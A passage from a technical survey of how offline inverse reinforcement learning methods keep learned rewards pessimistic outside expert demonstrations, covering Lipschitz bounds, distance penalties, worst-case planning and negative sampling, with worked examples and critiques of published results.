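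Kang and colleagues tested models that predict rewards. Each model had to choose a class or abstain, with a reward of 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best prediction without seeing the image is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. A model that falls back on this prediction for unfamiliar images will abstain, as a cautious designer would want.

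In imitation learning, the constant depends on how the designer labels and samples the data. If the data contain only expert steps, all labelled 1, the best guess that ignores the input is 1, and unfamiliar images will tend to score as high as the expert's. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and other examples falls back to D = 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 under −log(1 − D). The insertion task had 189 demonstrations among 8,000 episodes, and sampling in that proportion would give D = 0.024 and a reward of about 0.02.

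In that last case the objection is largely correct for typical unfamiliar images, because most of them would get a low reward. But the reward would be low because of the large number of non-expert episodes, not because of a slope bound.

A policy also does not encounter unfamiliar images at random. Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network, as an exception to their pattern. Hein and colleagues tested classifiers on noise images and found average confidence between 0.46 and 0.83, lower than on real test images for every dataset. They then searched near each noise image for one that raised the classifier's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 1.000 on all four datasets.

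A policy has less freedom than this search, since it can change the image only by moving the robot. A slope bound would also limit how much small changes can raise the score. Still, policy training optimizes for the highest score, and some unfamiliar inputs can score high even when the average over them is low.

### Measured rewards outside the demonstrations

Few papers report the values a learned reward assigns to states its demonstrations never reached. *SPLASH!* (2025) does this for a capture-the-flag game. It trained a reward on mediocre play, excluding every trajectory that scored above 2, and then compared predicted and true returns on better, unseen trajectories. The predictions followed the true returns closely, while those of an earlier method, D-REX, were too noisy to show clearly when play was improving.

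Here it was correct for the reward to rise outside the data, because the demonstrations were poor and better play was possible. A pessimistic reward would have underrated that better play. But the test trajectories came from the same imitation policy with less noise added, not from a policy trained to maximize predicted reward, so the result does not show how the network scores the states such a policy would reach.

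Other papers describe the risk but do not isolate it. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to states containing modelling clay, even if both objects have the same role in the task. *SR-Reward* adds negative samples to counter overestimation away from the demonstrations.

Comparisons of a slope bound with and without pessimism are even rarer, and none of these studies includes one. The large imitation studies varied the slope penalty, but only with discriminators that kept learning from the agents' behaviour. A direct test would train the same network on the same demonstrations four times, with a slope bound, a pessimistic term, both, or neither. It would then freeze each reward, train a policy on it, and compare r̂ with r* in the states that policy reaches.

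## Worst-case rewards and distance penalties

Neither a slope bound nor ordinary training determines whether r̂ rises or falls outside the data, but the designer can always use the lowest reward that smoothness allows. This is safe only if the smoothness assumption is about the true reward, r*. Suppose r* changes by at most L* per unit of distance, and r̂ is correct at the demonstrations. Then r* never falls below the lower envelope drawn with slope L*, so that envelope is pointwise pessimistic. On the rail with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, an L* of 0.5 guarantees that the true reward at position 5 is at least −0.5.

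### Planning for the worst environment

In *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues turned this idea into a planning method for batch reinforcement learning, an older name for offline reinforcement learning. They extended it in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments have continuous states, a finite list of actions and no randomness. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The designer also supplies a constant L_ρ that limits how fast the reward changes with the state, and a constant L_f that limits how fast the next state changes with the current one.

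An environment is compatible if it reproduces every recorded step and satisfies both Lipschitz bounds. For each sequence of actions, the min–max approach finds the lowest return across all compatible environments. It then picks the sequence for which this lowest return is highest.

This form of worst-case pessimism can rank policies because the recorded rewards fix the level of the reward. With demonstrations alone, that level could drop everywhere, which would make the worst-case rule useless. An offline IRL system has no recorded rewards, so it would have to rely on r̂'s values at the demonstrations to fix the level.

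Finding the worst environment exactly is NP-hard even for two steps, as Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) proved in *Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The original method, CGRL, instead computes a number that the worst return cannot fall below. It strings together recorded steps that use the planned actions, even if one step ends some distance from where the next begins, and charges for each gap:

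guaranteed return = sum over t of ( r_t − K_{T−t} · gap_t ), where K_n = L_ρ · (1 + L_f + … + L_f^{n−1}).

Here T is the number of steps in the plan, and t runs from 0 to T − 1. The gap is the distance from the end of the previous recorded step (or, for the first step, from the robot's starting state) to the beginning of the next one. K_n is the most that the return over n remaining steps can change per unit of distance.

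For example, suppose L_ρ is 0.5, L_f is 1, and the robot plans two steps from position 2. The data contain a "stay" step at position 2 with reward 1, and "move right" steps from positions 0 and 1 with rewards 0 and 0.5. Staying twice matches the "stay" record exactly at both steps, so its guaranteed return is 2. For moving right twice, the nearest record of moving right starts at position 1. Using it for the first step contributes 0.5 − 1 · 1 = −0.5. The record ends at position 2, so using it again for the second step leaves another gap of 1 and contributes 0.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 0. The guaranteed return of moving right twice is therefore −0.5, so the robot stays.

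Fonteneau and colleagues tested CGRL on a robot that had to cross a plane to a high-reward area. Between the two lay a puddle where rewards were very negative. When the recorded steps covered the whole reachable area, both CGRL and a standard method, fitted Q iteration, steered the robot around the puddle. The researchers then deleted the records with very negative rewards. CGRL still steered the robot around the puddle, but fitted Q iteration drove it through because it treated the area without records like its surroundings.

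The reduced dataset resembles expert demonstrations, which also contain few disasters. Both methods use nearby records to predict what happens in the gap, but only CGRL assumes the worst outcome consistent with those records. But this was one simple example, and the researchers supplied the constants.

The guarantee can also become very loose. If L_ρ is 0.5 and L_f is 1, a gap of 0.01 at the start of a 50-step plan lowers the guaranteed return by 0.25. If L_f is 1.1, the same gap lowers it by about 5.8, because small differences in state can grow at every step. The 2012 paper gives two tighter bounds for two-step plans. Both can still fall below the worst-case return, since an estimate that might exceed it would guarantee nothing. On a small benchmark with randomly drawn data, the tighter of the two was much closer to the true return than CGRL's bound on average, and led to better actions.

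### Two bounds from one assumption

Lipschitz value iteration, the method of Tang and colleagues, evaluates a given policy instead of searching for one. It assumes the policy's value function Q has slope at most η. To get an upper bound, it starts with high values at the recorded state-action pairs. Each round extends these values to other inputs with the upper envelope, then replaces each recorded pair's value with its reward plus γ times the envelope's value at the next pair. For a lower bound, it starts with low values and uses the lower envelope. With these starting values, each round can only tighten the bounds, and they remain valid if the method stops early.

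Suppose the only recorded pair has reward 1, and the policy's next pair is 0.5 away from it. With η = 2, the value at the next pair can differ from the value q at the recorded pair by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. With γ = 0.9, the upper bound adds this difference and solves q = 1 + 0.9(q + 1), which gives 19. The lower bound subtracts it and solves q = 1 + 0.9(q − 1), which gives 1. If the next pair were the same as the recorded one, both bounds would be 10.

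A cautious designer would compare policies by their lower bounds. Tang and colleagues suggest using the intervals for safe policy improvement, but also for encouraging exploration.

### The same constant used for exploration

Exploration was the original use of Lipschitz constants in optimisation. Malherbe and Vayatis trace this use to 1972 papers by Piyavskii and Shubert. The Piyavskii–Shubert method searches for a function's maximum by repeatedly evaluating the function where its upper envelope is highest and updating the envelope with the new value.

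On a rail from 0 to 5 with L = 0.5, the upper envelope peaks at position 5 with a value of 2.5, so the method would try position 5 next. If the true reward there were −0.5, the upper and lower envelopes would then coincide from position 2 to position 5, and a single trial would have corrected the optimism over that whole stretch.

Malherbe and Vayatis prove that, after any number of evaluations, their optimistic algorithm, LIPO, is at least as likely as random search to have found a value above any given level. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as the opposite principle because it encourages a policy to stay within the data rather than leave it, as optimism does.

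Fonteneau and colleagues also propose combining the cautious planner with a "max max" planner, which would choose the actions with the highest upper bound on the return. If both planners chose the same actions, further exploration might be unnecessary.

### Subtracting a distance penalty

A designer who already has a trained r̂ can lower it directly. Let n be the demonstrated input nearest to x, and D the distance between them. Suppose r̂ is within ε of r* at every demonstration. Then:

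- r̂(x) differs from r̂(n) by at most L̂ · D, because r̂ is smooth.
- r̂(n) differs from r*(n) by at most ε.
- r*(n) differs from r*(x) by at most L* · D, because r* is smooth.

The sum of the three limits is the earlier error bound plus ε:

|r̂(x) − r*(x)| ≤ (L̂ + L*) · D + ε.

Adding the right-hand side to r̂ gives an upper bound on the true reward, and subtracting it gives a lower bound:

r̂(x) − (L̂ + L*) · D − ε ≤ r*(x).

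Subtracting the distance penalty makes the reward pessimistic, while a smoother r̂ only reduces the penalty required. If L* is 1, a network with L̂ = 0.5 needs a penalty of 1.5 per unit of distance, and one with L̂ = 5 needs 6.

For example, let r̂(s) = 0.5s, and let the true reward match it up to state 2 and then fall by 1 per unit. The demonstrations cover states 0 to 2, so ε is 0.

| State | r̂ | r* | r̂ minus 1.5 per unit | r̂ minus 1 per unit |
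|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

The penalty of 1.5 lowers the estimate just to the true reward. The penalty of 1 leaves state 5 overrated by 1.5, which can be enough to make a risky move look better than a safe one.

The designer can also get a lower bound without using L̂. The true reward at x is at least r̂(n) − L* · D − ε, because r* can fall by at most L* · D between the nearest demonstration n and x. This bound is never worse than the penalised r̂, and is often better. If r̂ stayed flat at 1 beyond state 2 but the designer knew only that L̂ was at most 0.5, the penalised reward at state 5 would be 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, while the bound from the nearest demonstration would be 1 − 3 = −2. The guarantee therefore depends on the smoothness of r*, and a slope bound on the network matters only if the designer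 subtracts the penalty from r̂(x).

A smaller penalty is enough if r̂ and r* rise and fall together. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, bound a learned model's error using the slope of the error itself. For rewards, that slope is at most L̂ + L*, but if r̂ rises by 0.5 per unit and r* by 0.4, the error's slope is only 0.1. To use the smaller penalty, the designer would need to know that the two rewards agree this closely.

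Suh and colleagues penalise distance from the data when planning with a learned model of the environment. On a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole, an unpenalised planner chose a route outside the training data, while the penalised planner stayed inside. Their penalty applies to every state and action the planner considers, including those absent from the data. It grows roughly with the square of the distance, so whatever its weight, it is smaller than the linear penalty in the bound very close to the data.

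### Geometric Pessimism

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* makes the same argument for action values and calls its method Geometric Pessimism. Let Q* be the best return achievable after a given action, and Q̂ the learned estimate. The paper assumes that both are Lipschitz, with constants L* and L̂, and that they differ by at most ε on the data. Its theorem states that Q̂ − λD is at most Q* for every state and action if

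λ ≥ L̂ + L* + ε / d_min.

The last term is a problem because the paper defines d_min as the distance from the state-action pair in question to the nearest pair outside the dataset, which is zero if the pair is itself outside. The proof needs the smallest distance from any outside pair to the dataset instead. In a continuous space, outside pairs can be arbitrarily close to the data, so this distance is also zero. With ε = 0.1, a pair at distance 0.001 would require λ to exceed L̂ + L* by 100. On the data, D is zero, so no λ can correct an overestimate. Subtracting ε separately, as in the derivation above, repairs the proof.

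The paper justifies its smoothness assumptions by the structure of neural networks. This is reasonable for Q̂, but Q* depends on the environment and is not a neural network.

The algorithm also differs from the theorem. It joins each recorded state, after normalisation, to its action and computes the average distance to the ten nearest records. The 30% of records in the densest regions get no penalty. For the rest, the algorithm calculates a score U, which measures how far the average distance exceeds the 30% threshold, relative to a typical deviation. It then subtracts a penalty from the recorded reward:

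penalty = λ_base · (2 − 1.5 / (1 + U)) · U.

The penalty is 1.25 · λ_base for a record with U = 1 and 6.8 · λ_base for one with U = 4. The algorithm calculates these penalties once, before training, so they add almost nothing to the training time.

But it calculates them only for transitions in the dataset. In the theorem, D is zero for those transitions, so the penalty would apply only to pairs outside the dataset, and to all of them. The algorithm instead penalises rare records and has no term that directly lowers the value of unrecorded actions. This suits the method it modifies, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. The algorithm's penalty would not protect a policy that trains against r̂ in a simulator and reaches new states there.

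The paper tested the method on recordings from partly trained simulated robots, with five random seeds. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert.

| Dataset | IQL | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 80.09 ± 21.80 | 98.94 ± 5.33 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 43.68 ± 4.15 | 42.52 ± 3.04 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 80.17 ± 17.89 | 82.10 ± 13.39 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. The gain on Hopper is large, but with five seeds it is slightly less than two standard errors. The differences on the other two tasks are well within the noise. The results suggest that penalising sparse records can stabilise training on some data, but they do not test the theorem, because the penalties fall on different points and λ_base is a tuning parameter unrelated to L̂ or L*.

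The method was also applied to hospital records of sepsis treatment. In patients' last few recorded steps, the policy's choices matched the clinicians' 86.39% of the time, compared with 75.02% for IQL. Over all steps, the policy matched them less often than IQL did, 64.16% compared with 68.68%. Agreement with clinicians does not show whether patients would have done better under the policy.

### The unknown L*

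All of these guarantees need an upper limit on the slope of something the designer cannot fully observe. The steepest slope between any two data points is a natural estimate of L*, but with exact rewards it is either correct or too low, because no pair can be steeper than L*. In the example above, every pair of demonstrations between states 0 and 2 has a slope of 0.5, while the true reward falls by 1 per unit beyond state 2. A designer who relied on the sampled slopes would set the penalty to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 per unit, which is the penalty that failed.

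*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that L* is the steepest slope over the whole space, so nobody can estimate an upper bound on it without sampling every input. The data support only a lower confidence bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) notes a similar drawback in the LACKI estimator, whose estimates converge to the true constant but do not bound it from above for any finite sample. Even this convergence would not help if the demonstrations never left states 0 to 2, because the sampled slope would remain 0.5 however many there were.

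Tang and colleagues can detect some values of η that are too low. If the upper bound falls below the lower bound at a recorded point, no function with slopes of at most η fits the data, so they raise η by 10% and try again. In their experiments, the first estimate usually passed, but this only means that the data do not contradict η. A function can fit every recorded point and still have a bump between them that is steeper than η allows.

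Estimating L* is harder still in offline IRL because nobody observes r*. The designer could measure the slopes of r̂ between demonstrations, but those are slopes of the network, not of r*. If training keeps L̂ below 0.5, no measured slope will exceed 0.5, however steep the true reward is. The units of reward are also arbitrary, because doubling every reward doubles L* but leaves the best policies unchanged.

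Goal-based rewards have no finite L*, and Gottesman and colleagues argue that Q* is usually discontinuous in such tasks too. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A state from which the robot can barely reach the goal in one step has a value of 1, while a state slightly further away has a value of at most 0.9. These values differ by at least 0.1 however close the two states are, so no finite λ satisfies the condition in the Geometric Pessimism theorem.

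*Every Call is Precious* (2025) presents a search algorithm that does not need to estimate the unknown Lipschitz constant and that outperformed ten other methods across 30 test problems. But such an algorithm receives true values of the function as it searches, which an offline method does not. Offline, setting L* too low leaves the rewards of some states overestimated, while setting it too high makes the policy too conservative. With L* = 10 and L̂ = 0.5, the penalty for a state only 0.1 from the data is 1.05, more than the whole range of rewards in the demonstrations.

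Knowledge of the task may give a defensible value for the Lipschitz constant. For instance, an engineer might know how much worse an insertion can get for each millimetre of misalignment. That knowledge has to cover the region outside the demonstrations, including any edge where the part could fall.

A weaker guarantee does not require L*. If the penalty λ per unit of distance is greater than L̂, then for any x outside the demonstrations

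r̂(x) − λD ≤ r̂(n) + (L̂ − λ) · D < r̂(n).

A slope bound on the network is useful here because it tells the designer how large λ must be for every undemonstrated input to score below its nearest demonstration, and so below the best one. If r̂ rises by 0.5 per unit beyond position 2 and λ is 1, the penalised reward falls by 0.5 per unit, so the robot stays at position 2. But this ranking does not guarantee that the penalised reward is no higher than the true reward. If position 2.1 is over the edge of a table and has a true reward of −10, its penalised reward is still 0.95.

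## Training that pushes reward down outside the demonstrations

A distance penalty corrects r̂ after training. A designer can instead add negative samples to the training data, which are recorded or generated inputs outside the demonstrations that the network learns to score low.

### A third group for the critic

With expert data at position 2 and other data only at 0, a critic with slope at most 1 could keep rising past the expert. Suppose the designer puts negatives at both 0 and 4, each with half the weight. The critic then maximises

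f(2) − ½ f(0) − ½ f(4).

Under the slope bound, f(2) can exceed f(0) and f(4) by at most 2 each, so the best possible value is 2. To reach it, f must rise at slope 1 from 0 to 2 and fall at slope 1 from 2 to 4. If f(0) = 0, the critic between 0 and 4 is the tent f(s) = 2 − |s − 2|, which peaks at the expert's position.

This result also depends on the slope bound. Without it, f(2) can grow indefinitely, and the scores on either side of position 3 don't constrain the score there.

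The objective again places no constraint on the critic beyond position 4. If the critic starts rising there, it reaches 3 at position 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to position 7 and staying there gives a return of 22.66, compared with 20 for staying at position 2. The robot would first have to cross a dip in reward. Gradual training might not get it across, but a planner that looks far enough ahead would choose to cross.

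As with a low-scored demonstration, a negative protects positions within a radius equal to the difference between its score and the best score, divided by L. If training pushes the negative down as far as the bound allows, that difference is L times its distance from the expert data. The radius then equals that distance whatever L is, so a tighter slope bound would not extend it. For example, the negative at 4 is 2 units from the expert, so it protects positions up to 6.

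With a single expert point on a line, two negatives cover both directions. In more dimensions, a negative protects only some of the points that are as far from the expert point as it is, namely those within 60 degrees of its direction. In a hundred dimensions, covering every direction at that distance would take more than ten million negatives.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives a general version of this objective, although its experiments do not use it. Training minimises the average reward on sampled unfamiliar pairs minus the average reward on the dataset. Adding a constant to r̂ does not change this difference, so the network cannot reduce it by lowering every reward equally, but the objective also does not set the overall level of reward. The gap between the two averages can grow without limit unless something else, such as a slope bound, limits it.

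### Negatives that fill the space

Béthune and colleagues extend the tent to a whole region. Their target is the signed distance to the edge of the support, which is positive inside the support and negative outside it. If the demonstrations cover the rail from 0 to 2, the signed distance is 1 at position 1, 0 at positions 0 and 2, and −3 at position 5.

They use the loss of Serrurier and colleagues, but replace the 1 in its last term, called the hinge, with an adjustable margin m. The negatives fill a bounded box around the data, except for a gap of width 2m next to the support. The network has slope at most 1 by construction. Under these conditions, the best f, minus m, equals the signed distance on the data and on the negatives. The ingredients contribute different things:

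- The hinge keeps the data at m or above and the negatives at −m or below. The gap is only 2m wide, so the score at the edge of the data has to be exactly m. This fixes the level.
- The rest of the loss favours high scores on data and low scores on negatives, so the score falls as steeply as it can.
- The slope bound limits that fall to 1 per unit, which makes the score a distance.
- The negatives tell the network which way is down, everywhere in the box.

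The theorem covers any positive weight λ on the hinge, but its proof assumes the hinge is zero at the optimum, which requires a large enough λ. If most negatives lie to the left of the support, the loss without the hinge is lower when the score peaks towards the right-hand edge. Béthune and colleagues used λ = 100 in their two-dimensional tests.

In those tests, an ordinary network without the bound, trained with a standard classification loss against the same kind of negatives, reached slopes of at least 27 on the easiest of five datasets and 1,421 on the hardest. Its scores soon exceeded 1,000 in absolute value and could not be interpreted as distances.

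In high dimensions, random points in the box rarely land near the data, where the boundary is. The method therefore starts from random points and moves each one a random fraction of the way to the current boundary, following the network's gradient. It then trains the network on these new negatives and repeats, without needing to interact with an environment.

For tables of numbers, the box is ten standard deviations wide in each direction, and a simple rule rejects anything outside it. For images, the box contains every possible image, so the theorem in principle covers them all. But a network trained on photographs of cats ranked a cat above a dog only about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Béthune and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of Euclidean distance between pixels.

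The signed distance would make a poor reward by itself. On the rail, it peaks at position 1, in the middle of the demonstrations, but the task reward is highest at position 2. The signed distance is more useful as a penalty: the designer can set its positive values to zero, multiply by a weight, and add the result to r̂. This gives an approximate distance penalty without searching for the nearest demonstration each time.

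### Lower values for perturbed states

Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, make their negatives by adding noise to demonstrated states. In their method, Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS), the designer already knows the reward, which is −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal. What the network learns is V(s), the expert's expected return from state s. They call V conservatively extrapolated if, up to a small error,

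V(s) = the expert's value at s, when s is a demonstrated state

V(s) = the expert's value at the nearest demonstrated state − λ · the distance to it, otherwise.

Training for the second condition takes a demonstrated state s, adds Gaussian noise to get s̃, and fits V(s̃) to V(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖. This treats s as the demonstrated state nearest to s̃, which is a good approximation when the demonstrations form a thin sheet in a space of many dimensions, because random noise is then almost perpendicular to the sheet. The approximation would fail on the rail, where noise might move position 1 to 1.3, and training would lower the value of 1.3 even though the demonstrations cover it.

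The policy starts from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. It samples random variations on the cloned action, uses a learned model to predict the next state for each, and takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest V.

The penalty weight λ must be large enough to keep the robot from straying from the demonstrations for a higher value. Suppose one action leaves the robot 0.05 from a demonstrated state worth −10, and another leaves it 0.3 from a demonstrated state worth −8. The actions' values are −10 − 0.05λ and −8 − 0.3λ, so the robot takes the first only if λ is above 8.

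The self-correction theorem generalises this. It assumes that cloning is accurate on demonstrated states, that the learned model is accurate near them, and that the policy, the value function and the dynamics are all Lipschitz. It also assumes that from any state slightly off the demonstrations, some action close to the expert's brings the robot nearer to the demonstrated states. The theorem does not apply to a robot that has fallen off a cliff, because no such action exists there.

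If λ exceeds a threshold that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the value function, the robot stays within a small distance ε of the demonstrated states. This is because smoothness limits how much value the robot can gain by taking a shortcut, and the λ term pushes it back toward those states. If the expert also makes steady progress, the robot ends up near a state whose value is close to the goal's.

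Luo and colleagues trained VINS without interaction with the environment and tested it on simulated robot tasks. The table gives percentage success rates, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Cloning | VINS | VINS without negatives | VINS without the cloned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, 100 | 66.8 | 75.7 | 48.5 | 28.5 |
| Pick and place, 200 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 43.6 |
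| Push, 100 | 37.3 | 44.0 | 29.3 | 14.3 |
| Push, 200 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 38.7 | 24.9 |

Without negatives, the robot did worse with the learned value function than it would have by copying the expert. Negatives alone were not enough, because success fell even further when the search no longer started from the cloned action. The learned dynamics model was probably part of the cause, since replacing it with the true dynamics raised success from 28.5 to 51.4.

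### A reward that decays with distance

*SR-Reward* uses perturbed demonstrations to lower the reward itself. It builds the reward from a successor representation, a vector that summarises where the expert's behaviour leads:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · average of M(s′, a′).

Here φ(s, a) joins a learned embedding of the state to the action, and s′ and a′ are the expert's next state and action. Each entry of M is the discounted sum of one feature from the current step on. The reward is the length of M, which tends to be high where the expert spends a lot of time.

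For example, suppose we ignore the actions and γ is 0.9. If the expert stays forever in a state whose feature vector has length 1, M has length 10. One step earlier, in a state whose feature vector also has length 1 but is orthogonal to the first, M has one part of length 1 and another of length 9, so its length is √82, or about 9.06. The reward therefore rises towards the state where the expert stays. An extra loss term discourages rewards above 1 to keep their scale manageable.

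This loss uses only expert steps and leaves the length of M free elsewhere. The negative samples are meant to fix that. Training adds Gaussian noise to a recorded state and action, then measures the distance between the original and perturbed pairs in the space of embeddings and actions. It fits the reward of the perturbed pair to the original reward times

exp(−distance / σ²).

The robot manipulation experiments used σ = 0.3, so σ² was 0.09. A perturbed pair at distance 0.09 should get 37% of the original reward, and one at distance 0.3 should get under 4%.

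A strict slope bound would keep the reward network from fitting this decay. If the original reward is 1, a network with slope at most 1 must give at least 0.91 to a pair at distance 0.09, far above the target of 0.37. The decay starts with a slope of about 11, so the designer would have to set the bound at least that high.

To test the effect of negative samples, the paper added increasing noise to expert trajectories from a task in which a simulated hand moves a ball, then summed the learned rewards along each trajectory. With negative samples, the total dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and fell much more steeply as the noise grew. Without them, expert and corrupted trajectories scored about the same, and even heavy noise lowered the total only modestly. The reward learned without negative samples changes slowly, so it does little to distinguish corrupted trajectories from expert ones. The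 test favours the network trained with negative samples, though, because its training included the same kind of noise.

Combined with SparseQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, the full method beat behavioural cloning on two difficult manipulation tasks, scoring 71.03 against 51.41 on stacking cubes and 51.64 against 20.26 on turning a tap. The stacking score varied a lot between the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 18.41. On eight other simulated tasks, SparseQL with the learned reward came within ten points of SparseQL with the true reward, or beat it. For every run, the paper reports the checkpoint that did best in the simulator, which can't be identified fully offline.

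Those comparisons evaluate the whole system, including the offline algorithm, so they do not isolate the effect of the negatives. In a separate ablation on the manipulation tasks, training with negatives gave results similar to or better than training without them, and the benefit was larger on the harder tasks. The exponential decay also beat a linear penalty like the one in VINS, especially on stacking cubes. Too much noise or too gentle a decay hurt performance.

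The noise only reaches inputs near the demonstrations. *SR-Reward* acknowledges that its reward can still be too high for pairs far from them, and recommends it for offline use, where the policy explores little. The paper also tested the frozen reward outside that setting, by training a policy on it in a simulator for the HalfCheetah running task. Using negatives to train the reward helped somewhat, but the policy still did notably worse than one trained on the true reward.

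### Negatives from the policy's own path

Noise around the demonstrations may miss the places a policy actually goes. CLARE, the algorithm of Yue and colleagues, uses those places as its negatives. It learns a model of the environment from expert recordings and lower-quality ones, and runs the current policy inside the model. It then updates the reward to minimise

average r̂ on the imagined steps − average r̂ on expert steps − average of β · r̂ on all recorded steps + a regulariser.

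If r̂ rises beyond position 2 on the rail, the policy moves to 5 in the model, and the next update lowers r̂ there. This resembles the correction in GAIL, but uses trajectories generated by the model. It works only where the model is accurate. If the model wrongly predicts that the rail ends at 3, the policy never reaches 5 in the model, and r̂ stays high there.

CLARE uses the weight β to handle uncertain predictions. It trains several models and estimates prediction error from their uncertainty. Where the prediction for an expert step looks unreliable, β cancels the upward push on that step's reward. The same total push then goes to the steps, expert or not, that the models predict well.

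Yue and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's true average reward can fall below the expert's. One term in the bound is the model's average error along the policy's path, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this factor is 198, so an average error of 0.01 contributes 1.98. Rewards in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2, and the bound adds almost no information unless the model is extremely accurate.

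The experiments are more encouraging. With 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones, CLARE scored 2,874 on the Walker2d task, and the best competing method scored 257. But with expert data alone, another method, IQ-Learn, did better on Hopper.

One baseline kept an ordinary learned reward and made the value function conservative instead. On Walker2d, with expert and medium-quality data, it scored 20 and CLARE scored 3,613. This favours a conservative reward, but the evidence is weak because CLARE's own team assembled the baseline. The team also trained a fresh policy in the real simulator on CLARE's finished reward, and training was more stable than with the true reward. *SR-Reward* did less well in a similar test. The difference may arise because CLARE's negatives follow the policy, but the two methods also differ in many other ways.

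### Conservatism in the value function

Park describes BiCQL-ML, which alternates between a value function Q and a reward. The conservative part is a penalty on Q:

α · average over recorded steps of ( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in the recorded state. Minimising it lowers the values of other actions relative to the recorded one. If the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q, the bracket is also the negative log-probability of the recorded action. With expert data, penalising unseen actions and imitating the expert are therefore the same operation.

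The reward update contains no penalty on reward outside the demonstrations. It fits r̂(s, a) to Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state, using only recorded steps. For any other input, r̂ is whatever the network extrapolates. The convergence proof assumes the reward is Lipschitz in the network's parameters, which does not bound how sharply it changes from one state to another.

To evaluate the method, Park fixed the reward and trained new policies on it in the simulator with an ordinary algorithm. These policies no longer had the conservative Q to protect them, and nothing had pushed down the reward they were trained on. With a single demonstration, they still did better than the baselines on three of four tasks, which is good evidence for the reward on those tasks.

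Luo and colleagues raise a further objection to penalising unseen actions. If the expert never strays off course, the demonstrations don't show how to get back. The corrective action is then unseen, so penalising it discourages recovery. VINS therefore lowers the values of unseen states instead.

### Novelty as a penalty

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, avoid negative samples altogether. Their method, ReLOAD, starts with a network f that has random weights and never changes. A second network g learns to reproduce f's output on expert transitions. The reward for a transition x is

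r̂(x) = −‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

g should predict f poorly on transitions unlike the expert's. This approach is close to random expert distillation, the frozen reward in the 2020 study by Blondé and colleagues. Unlike a slope bound, the formula caps the reward at zero. A well-fitted demonstration already scores just below zero, so an unfamiliar transition can score as high as the demonstrations but not much higher.

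The paper's theorem, that the average error is larger over a broad dataset than over the expert's, does not establish that unfamiliar transitions score lower. Its proof starts from the assumption that the error is larger on some part of the data outside the expert's support, but this does not imply that the error is larger on average over all the data outside. If the expert's average error is 1, and a tenth of the outside data has error 2 and the rest 0, the outside average is 0.2. Even if the claim about averages were correct, individual states could still have a small error, and a policy could learn to reach them.

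The learned rewards were useful in practice. Chaudhary and Behera used them to label recorded data, then trained implicit Q-learning on that data. The total score over nine locomotion datasets was 733.2, compared with 692.4 for the same algorithm with true rewards. However, they had used the true rewards to pick the best trajectory as the expert. The policy also learned only from recorded steps, so training never used the reward of an unrecorded transition.

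### Which pessimism each method provides

Most of these methods are designed for relative pessimism, the sense, of the four, in which unfamiliar inputs score below demonstrated ones. Several achieve only a local form, in which an input scores below the nearest demonstration but may score above others.

| Method | What it lowers | Sense of pessimism | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance (Béthune and colleagues) | a score for each input | relative | in the box that the negatives fill |
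| VINS (Luo and colleagues) | state values | relative, local form | near demonstrated states |
| *SR-Reward* | rewards | relative, local form | near demonstrated pairs |
| CLARE (Yue and colleagues) | rewards | worst-case, measured against the recorded data | where the policy goes in the learned model |
| BiCQL-ML (Park) | action values | relative | unrecorded actions in recorded states |
| ReLOAD (Chaudhary and Behera) | rewards | relative, if novelty raises the error | no guaranteed region |

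CLARE is worst-case because its policy maximises its return relative to that of the recorded steps, under the least favourable reward that the regulariser allows. The policy's visits in the model then approach a mixture of the expert's behaviour and the other recorded behaviour. This is similar to how worst-case pessimism without further assumptions reduced to copying the expert.

None of the methods makes r̂ pointwise pessimistic, because the designer sets the targets for the negatives without knowing r*. In *SR-Reward*, for instance, the reward is a length, so it cannot fall below zero. If the true reward for dropping the part is −10, r̂ overestimates it by at least 10, even after perfect training on negatives.

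VINS comes closest to a true lower bound because its reward is given, which fixes the level of the values. If the expert's value falls by at most λ per unit of distance from the demonstrations, the extrapolated V never exceeds the expert's value by more than the fitting error. Choosing such a λ requires the same kind of outside knowledge as choosing L*.

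## Which distance decides what counts as nearby

Slope bounds, distance penalties and noise-based negatives all rely on a distance between inputs. On the rail, choosing the distance was easy because only position mattered. A real robot has joint angles, speeds and camera images, and the designer must decide how to combine these into one distance before L and λ have any meaning.

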